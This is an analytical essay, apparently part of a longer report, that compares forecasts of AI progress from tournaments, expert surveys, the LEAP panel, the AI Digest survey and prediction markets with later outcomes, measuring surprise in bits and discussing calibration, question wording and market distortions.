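The superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad medal come from a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, describes how it ran. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, the organisers merged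 each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could argue and revise their forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the results, explains that they hoped this would combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' judgment and lead the two groups to converge. The groups did not converge in most categories of risk, so it still makes sense to measure their surprise separately.

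Minerva's result came out early in the tournament, close to the deadline for the first forecasts, and the superforecasters seem to have overlooked it at first. Their initial 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's existing score. They raised their forecasts later, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The tournament therefore tests forecasters who had the chance to learn from one large forecasting error.

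By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes on four measures of AI progress: MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The last two columns show these probabilities as surprisal.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts (bits) | Superforecasters (bits) |
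|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Every outcome surprised the superforecasters more than it surprised the experts. The difference averaged 1.5 bits, which means the experts assigned nearly three times as much probability to what happened.

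That difference is more reliable than either average, because surprisal depends on how the organisers divided the possible scores into ranges, and the Institute's summary gives the probabilities but not the boundaries between ranges. Someone who spread her probability evenly over five ranges would get 2.3 bits whatever happened. So the experts' average of 2.2 bits could mean they were hardly surprised or, if the ranges were wide, surprised quite a lot.

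### Averages and shared causes

In the bottom row of the table, the surprisal of the average probability again differs from the average surprisal. The superforecasters' average probability of 9.7% has a surprisal of 3.4 bits, but their four surprisals average 3.7 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 7.5%. For the experts, the figures are 2.0 and 2.2 bits. The average surprisal is always at least as high because the logarithm gives more weight to the lowest probabilities.

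One very low forecast can raise a group's average surprisal sharply while barely changing its average probability. If the superforecasters had given the Olympiad medal 0.023% instead of 2.3%, their average probability would have fallen only from 9.7% to 9.2%, but their average surprisal would have risen from 3.7 to 5.4 bits. Anyone comparing groups should also report the separate figures, since there are only four.

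The Olympiad result also entered the table differently from the other outcomes. For MATH and MMLU, forecasters predicted the best score in 2024, so those questions would have resolved however fast progress was. For the Olympiad, they predicted the year in which AI would win gold, and that question resolved by mid-2025 only because AI won so soon. This is the selection problem that affects "years early", and here it adds the largest surprise in the set. Without the Olympiad, the averages are 1.8 bits for the experts and 3.2 for the superforecasters. Progress was still faster than the superforecasters expected, but by less than the full table suggests.

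Adding the four surprisals does not give the surprisal of all four outcomes together, because the outcomes are not independent. GPT-4 set the MMLU record reported in Steinhardt's 2023 follow-up, and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the MATH record. Better language models also read long passages better, and the systems that won gold at the Olympiad in 2025 were language models. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' total of 15.0 bits would correspond to a one in 32,000 event, and the experts' total of 9.0 bits to about one in 500.

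The probability that all four outcomes happen can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. If the superforecasters believed that an Olympiad medal by 2025 would always come with the three high benchmark scores, their surprisal for the whole set would be the medal's 5.4 bits. With the same belief, the experts' would be 3.5 bits. If the outcomes tend to occur together, each group's surprisal for the set is somewhere between this figure and its total.

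Well before the 2024 questions resolved, Steinhardt suspected that the forecasts were too low. In August 2023 he used the newer forecasts on Metaculus as a stand-in for the outcomes. If a forecast is well calibrated, the outcome should exceed its 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. The method gives an early warning, but it is no more reliable than the newer forecasts.

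Some of the tournament's forecasts about the inputs to AI went wrong even sooner. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* points out that a then-current estimate of how much computation a dollar buys was already outside the participants' 90% range. Their forecast of the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was also already wrong.

### The rest of the tournament's record

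Some technologies, however, moved more slowly than the participants expected. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

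These misses affect how much credit the experts deserve for their AI forecasts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI and climate experts were largely different people, so the AI experts may have understood their field better. But the same pattern would appear if specialists were optimistic about the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

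Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The two groups could be equally accurate overall despite the 1.5-bit gap on AI because the four AI outcomes are a small part of the set. Other research doesn't settle which kind of forecaster to trust. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such contests, found surprisingly few studies that compare experts with skilled generalists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

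Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical forecasts, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both baselines. "No change" would have done badly on MATH, where the record rose by 19 points in the year after Minerva. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

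In the tournament, forecasters whose overall record was no better than a simple extrapolation gave low probabilities to several related results in one fast-moving field. This supports a narrower claim than "forecasters failed to see AI coming". Forecasters' short-run accuracy was also not associated with their views on extinction risk.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which depends on his judgment rather than a benchmark score. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts put it at 9%. If he does affirm it, the surprisal will be 6.6 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts.

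### Was progress surprising, or were the forecasters bad?

A high surprisal can mean that something unusual happened or that the forecasters did a poor job. In 2022, Steinhardt raised the second possibility about his own results and gave three possible reasons for it. The pay was low, at about $20 per person for each question, because each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool was spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, which could have made their ranges too narrow. The participants may also have lacked the right skills, since most forecasting contests are about geopolitics.

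Steinhardt answered with forecasts that avoided some of these problems. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, had published his own predictions for the contest, and the MATH result was also extreme relative to his forecast. Lifland later said his MATH forecast hadn't reached the software's limit. He would probably have put more weight on high scores with a more flexible tool, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, where the software may have mattered more, he thought there was a 40% chance that a better tool would have brought the result inside his 90% range.

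Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for their record and their interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Their software let them make the distribution as wide as they liked. Minerva's score of 50.3% in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

This reply deals well with the complaints about pay and software, but it is less convincing as proof that nobody could have done better. One reader pointed out that researchers had tried only a few models on MATH at the time of the forecasts, and that scores on new benchmarks sometimes rise quickly. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought even a score of 80% on MATH deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted to having the benefit of hindsight. A forecast that wide would have lowered the surprisal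 even if nobody had foreseen Minerva.

Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022, based on conversations and his own expectations, he believed the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. A year later, the AI experts in the XPT seemed to have done better than the superforecasters. He suspected effort partly explained the difference, because his earlier impression came from casual hallway remarks, while tournament participants gave numerical forecasts and were paid a little for accuracy. The experts who chose to take part may also have been unusually good.

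A larger set of questions gives a better idea of how well people forecast AI progress. In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a 111-question AI forecasting tournament from Metaculus, and 69 of the questions had resolved clearly by June 2023. The analysis looked at where each actual value fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. The values should be spread evenly over the percentiles if the forecasts are well calibrated, and pile up at the high end if forecasters consistently underestimate progress. The 69 questions showed no sign of bias in either direction.

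Two opposing biases cancelled out in that overall result. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that error. The hardware questions are a doubtful guide to AI because some concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the largest misses came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The evidence that forecasters were too low on benchmarks is stronger than the evidence that they were too high on the other measures.

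The forecasts in Metaculus's AI tournament were not very accurate. On the site's logarithmic score for numerical questions, higher is better, and zero is what a forecaster would get by treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero. That share is not necessarily poor, since even a forecaster who knew the exact odds for the sum of two dice would score above zero only two times in three. In an earlier and smaller set of AI questions, a mixture of top forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.77, so low scores are not inevitable for the subject.

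The errors give the objection some support. When the forecasters were too optimistic, the actual value fell below the 10th percentile of their distribution more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If they had been well calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. Their distributions were therefore too narrow on that side, so part of the surprisal they recorded must come from overconfidence.

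Metaculus has published a more favourable analysis of 152 resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, its community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. An earlier critic called the site's AI forecasts close to chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207 on average when the true chance of an event is between 30% and 70%. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. On the 88 numerical questions, the community's average CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for treating all values as equally likely.

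The reply shows that a mediocre score may reflect hard questions as much as bad forecasters. But a forecast that treats all values as equally likely is a low standard to beat. The individual forecasters in the XPT did not beat a simple trend, and Metaculus did not compare its forecasts with one.

The Open Philanthropy analysis concluded with 80% confidence that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to 2023, but suggested that forecasters had probably begun to correct for it. Later evidence fits this. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, they expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. They were much too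 low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with a forecast of 62% and a result of 82%. These people were not typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their accuracy shows that people who already expected rapid progress could foresee the benchmark results, but it is weak evidence of what the Hypermind participants of 2021 would have predicted.

Their largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. One forecaster, who writes the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, took the same survey in December 2024 and also guessed somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains part of the error. But someone who started from the correct figure,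 about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple in a year would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

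## Expert surveys and panels compared with what happened

Surveys reach many more experts than tournaments do and can cover events decades away, but each person puts in much less effort. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by writing to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Answering takes about 15 minutes, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, compared with dozens of hours for the XPT. In 2023, AI Impacts offered respondents $50, regardless of whether their forecasts came true.

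*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how the 2022 and 2023 rounds worked. Half the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The group's median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, and "years early" is counted from that date. The 10% and 90% years mark the ends of an 80% range, and a task that becomes feasible outside that range counts as a miss.

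It is hard to judge whether these forecasts came true, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to. A system that performs the task shows that it was feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried.

The survey's response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts replies that about 10% is normal for a mailing of this size, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. A low rate distorts the forecast dates only if respondents and non-respondents hold different views. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and they expected human-level AI sooner. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 round, adds that researchers at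 the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. If they also expect faster progress, the under-representation of both groups makes the survey's dates later than those of the whole field.

### The 2016 forecasts, scored

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and covered 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked which of these tasks AI systems had publicly performed by February 2023, six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so he compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years. By his estimate, the experts had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were.

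Levermore first calculated a Brier score of 0.19. It rose to 0.21 after readers persuaded him to change two rulings, one on playing the video game StarCraft and one on explaining moves in a game. The whole increase came from changing the explaining task from "no" to "yes", because the experts had given it only about a 10% chance. They had given StarCraft a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so changing that ruling had no effect.

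Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. When he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31.

The experts scored about the same as a simpler baseline that gives every task the same probability. Ten of the 32 tasks is 31%, and giving every task that chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that percentage in 2016, but the experts' own expected total of nine implies 28%, which scores 0.22. The shuffling shows that the experts had some idea which tasks would come first, but they lost that advantage on tasks they had rated much too high or too low. Levermore thought his method might penalise the experts, because he rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Drawing straight lines between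 the stated points instead gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding made little difference.

The total was accurate because large errors cancelled out. In Levermore's judgment, AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. The same straight-line method puts numbers on this:

| Tasks | Expected to be feasible | Judged feasible |
|---|---|---|
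| Seven games and three robotics tasks | 4.1 | 1 |
| Six tasks of coding, answering questions, essay writing and explaining | 1.6 | 5 |
| All 32 tasks | 9.2 | 10 |

The survey would have made the experts look far too optimistic if it had asked only the first group of questions, and far too cautious if it had asked only the second. AI Impacts chose the mix before anyone knew the results, but a different reasonable mix could have reversed the conclusion.

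One reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* suggested that the experts might have been lucky. Scoring the forecasts again would test this better, because by the summer of 2026 the experts' median dates had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks.

### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

The largest error, measured by how many years early a development came, is from the latest round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Benjamin Todd, a writer who also takes part in a forecasting panel, compared several groups' expectations with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that the researchers' median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the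 Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). Thousands of AI agents had worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours. By late November, AI had also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

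The result therefore came about 28 years early. "Such as" leaves room for argument about which problems count, but a looser reading gives the same year. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture among the long-standing problems that AI helped to resolve in 2026. The definition of "feasible" could shift the date slightly. If a laboratory could have built such a system within a year, the task was already feasible some time before September 2026, and the error could be closer to 29 years.

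The 28-year gap depends heavily on how far away the median was, so it can exaggerate the surprise. Suppose the researchers had thought the breakthrough equally likely in each year, provided it hadn't already happened. A median 29 years away would then imply a chance of about 4% within the first 21 months, or 4.6 bits of surprisal. That is less than the superforecasters' 5.4 bits for the Olympiad medal. If the researchers thought early success less likely than later success, the surprisal would be higher.

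Other people gave very different probabilities for nearly the same event. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, which gives a surprisal of only 0.7 bits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a split among the experts between 81% and 30%. Todd's own forecast was 7% by December 2027, or 3.8 bits.

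Much of this difference comes from the deadlines. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of a proof by 2040 gets the same score whether the proof comes in 2026 or 2039. Todd's deadline was much closer, so his low probability counted against him. Todd also picked this task from dozens in the survey after AI had succeeded at it, so the 28 years are weak evidence of how wrong the researchers were in general.

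### How the wording changes the date

Every round has included a question about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference comes from the format.

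Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) found the same effect in a 2019 survey, where people who named years gave dates 57% closer than people who gave probabilities. The effect is less consistent for specific tasks. Levermore checked ten tasks from 2016 and found that asking for probabilities led to later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

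The format of a survey question can change the measured surprise even if respondents' beliefs don't differ. In 2016, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song answered 10 years. Those asked for the probability that it would happen within 10 years answered 27.5%. If AI had done this within 10 years, the surprisal would have been 1.0 bit under the first format and 1.9 bits under the second.

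Describing the goal differently changes the answers even more. AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, which sounds like much the same thing as machines doing every task better and more cheaply. In 2023 the median date for this was 2116, 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The questions about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and did not tell respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference obviously explains a 69-year gap. If machines reach this level in 2035, the median forecast will have been wrong by 12 years or by 81, depending on which question an analyst uses.

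The analyst's method adds further uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves and averaging both involve judgment calls. Levermore's table of the 2016 answers gives 2046 for an AI-written bestseller, which is the median reply to one version of the question. Zhang and colleagues worked from fitted curves and give a median of 2059 for the same survey.

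Wording also caused trouble for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of regular surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question was what percentage of panellists would, by 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. The Institute at first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism from readers of *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario may also be nearly certain that the scenario won't happen, so calculating surprisal from the 23% would be meaningless.

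### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP improves on one-off surveys by repeatedly asking the same people about many near-term outcomes. Its panel consists of AI experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters, and members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025, and his review compares the panel's early forecasts with results up to autumn 2026.

| Measure, by the end of 2026 | Panel | Todd | Result so far |
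|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | Averages well below 23% in all three groups | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

On the first two benchmarks, scores passed Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 a year early, and most of the panel had forecast lower scores than he had. He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030, so by his forecast the score of 94% in September 2026 came more than three years early.

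Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought too little about how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 10% to 20% is the same kind of step as going from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects the score to rise by two points each time will forecast far too low a score.

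The METR time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system can complete with a given rate of success. The panel's forecasts for it come from a later wave, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The best system then had a time horizon of 1.5 hours, but on 8 May METR, the research organisation that runs the test, added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was less than half an hour below the medians of the experts and superforecasters.

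The experts' answers in that wave also fit together poorly. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, systems would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The simpler explanation is that people answer questions about dates more cautiously than questions about next year's score, though the experts may have expected a sharp slowdown.

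Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the company heads predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. The groups also differed consistently across LEAP as a whole, with the public expecting less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio.

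This ranking is less certain than the finding that most forecasts were too low. Todd compared medians and averages with outcomes, which shows the size of each error but not how much probability each group gave to higher scores. He also chose a few measures from a much larger set, all in areas where AI has advanced quickly. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A comparison that gave those questions equal weight would make the panel look better.

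### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey offers a contrast because its respondents already expected rapid progress. Their forecasts were within a point of the result on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, forecasting 1.1 against a best score of 1.13. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they forecast 60%. Epoch AI first graded this against a score of 66.3% and later corrected the score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

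The accuracy on FrontierMath owes a lot to the survey's timing. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and partway through, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. People who answered later gave much higher numbers. The combined median mixed these early forecasts with later ones from people who knew about o3.

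Even so, these forecasters expected much faster progress than most LEAP panellists, who answered months later. They forecast 40% by the end of 2025, while most of the panellists forecast less than 32% by the end of 2026.

Out-of-date information explains part of the error on Cybench. The organisers told respondents the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The respondents' median forecast of 62% was 27 points above 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, halving the distance to the actual score of 82%. Epoch AI found another reason in respondents' comments. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, since these could attract scrutiny.

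The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models before adding safeguards. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the level for autonomous action would too. Both rose, so the surprisals were 0.7 and 0.6 bits. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that the level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. It did, for a surprisal of 1.7 bits. Forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expertise.

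OpenAI complicated that last ruling by rewriting its system of risk levels in April 2025, and AI Digest then expected to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" based on a newer model, GPT-5.2. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI had dropped the category.

The forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Expecting fast technical progress did not help them predict the public's reaction to it. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later.

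### What repeated waves show

Because AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, its surveys show how expectations changed as well as how they compared with events.

| Round | Respondents | Median date, high-level machine intelligence | Median date, all occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

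A forecaster who uses her information well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to forecast an earlier date next year, she should forecast it now. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that forecasters adjust too slowly to new evidence, and that readers could improve on the latest forecast by moving it further in that direction.

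The dates for high-level machine intelligence fit this pattern, but three revisions are weak evidence. If each revision were equally likely to move the date earlier or later, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The first revision also moved the date by only one year, and the date for automating all occupations moved later by 28 years before it started to move earlier.

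Earlier surveys weaken the pattern further. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040–2050 from a survey in 2012 and 2013, so the 2024 date is roughly a return to what experts had predicted a decade before. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the median date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be due to chance.

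A better argument for slow adjustment is that forecast dates should normally move later as time passes without the event. Suppose someone in 2016 thought high-level machine intelligence had the same chance of arriving each year if it hadn't already, with a median of 2061. After six years without it, her median should be 2067. The researchers' median in 2022 was 2060, so they had become more optimistic about the pace of AI even though their date barely moved. By the same reasoning, the fall to 2042 understates how much their views changed. The correction would be smaller for someone who had concentrated her probability around 2061.

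Shorter-range forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, however, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Judged by researchers' later forecasts, those made in 2016 were too early for many of these tasks and too late for general human-level AI.

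Different people answered each time, which makes it hard to tell changes of mind from changes in the sample. AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, although respondents from the new venues held similar views to the others. LEAP avoids this problem by comparing the same people's answers. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology like credit cards, 8 is electricity and 9 is agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed. Most individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that.

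The superforecasters shifted their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. In the 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

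Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' date for a 50% chance moves to about 2057. Yet in December 2024, AI Impacts respondents had given 2042 for a harder goal, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's experts answered after another 16 months of rapid progress and still gave a later date for the easier goal, so the choice of experts and wording mattered more than the progress in between.

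## Prediction markets and asset prices

A survey records what people believe on the day they answer, and a year or more may pass before the next one. Market prices change whenever someone trades, so they can show what people expected the day before a piece of news and how much their expectations had changed by the day after. Unlike survey respondents, traders also lose money when they are wrong.

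In a prediction market, the usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the event a 30% chance expects to profit by buying the contract for less than 30 cents or selling it for more, and such trades push the price towards what traders believe. Observers therefore read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%, although the people who bet the most have the most influence on the price.

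The last price before an event gives its surprisal. The price change afterwards shows how far the news moved traders' beliefs, and it can be informative even when the news does not settle the contract. For example, a breakthrough on one mathematical problem may raise the price of a contract on another problem.

### What else affects a price

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the Millennium problems, and the US exchange Kalshi sells contracts on when it will next award a prize. In February 2026, according to Octagon AI (2026), a site that tracks such prices, a "yes" contract for an award before 2027 cost 6 cents and a "no" contract cost 97 cents. Together they cost $1.03 and were certain to pay $1, so the prices imply a probability between 3% and 6%. An award before 2027 would therefore have a surprisal of 4.1 to 5.1 bits.

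Trading costs distort surprisal most when prices are low. If it costs a cent to trade, nobody has a reason to correct a price of 3 cents that should be 4, or one of 50 cents that should be 51. The first error changes the surprisal by 0.4 bits and the second by only 0.03. Forgone interest can also keep low prices too high. A trader who is certain that an event priced at 3 cents won't happen within a year can buy "no" for 97 cents and collect $1, a return of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, she has no reason to make the trade, and the price can stay at 3 cents even if informed people think the event is practically impossible. Some exchanges pay interest on traders' money, which reduces this problem.

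When a market has few traders, a single order can move the price a long way. Kalshi's contract on an award before 2028 went from 20 cents to 12, up to 40 and back down to 16 within about a week in February 2026, although nobody had solved a Millennium problem. Traders had exchanged only 5,537 contracts, each worth at most a dollar. An analyst who needed the "last price before the news" could have got very different figures depending on the day.

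Leaks make news look less surprising than it was to the public, because people with advance knowledge push the price up before the announcement. Semafor's *View* argues that Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have either a massive insider-trading problem or the appearance of one. It expects them to act, since traders avoid markets they think are rigged, but notes that insiders also help the platforms by moving prices towards the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* similarly argues that insider trading is bad for traders but good for people who want information. It makes surprise harder to measure, because the last price before the announcement reflects what insiders knew, so a price from some weeks earlier is safer.

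Outsiders often cannot tell whether a leak has happened. Futurism's *Anonymous Kalshi User Makes Huge Bet That the White House Is About* describes a bet of nearly $100,000 that the US government would confirm the existence of alien life or technology by the end of the year. A second bet, almost twice as large, followed 35 minutes later. No new revelation had come out in the days before, and an expert on these markets thought the bettor could be an insider or a beginner.

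A contract's wording can also make its price a poor measure of the event that interests an analyst. Kalshi's terms, reproduced in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, require the Clay Institute to announce an award, and a disproof does not normally count. The Institute's rules call for a two-year wait after publication, so the contract's 3% price in June for an award in 2026 is weak evidence of the chance of a proof that year. Polymarket's 2025 contract had looser terms, according to Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025*. An official statement from the Institute that someone had solved a problem would have been enough, even without a prize.

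### The Riemann hypothesis

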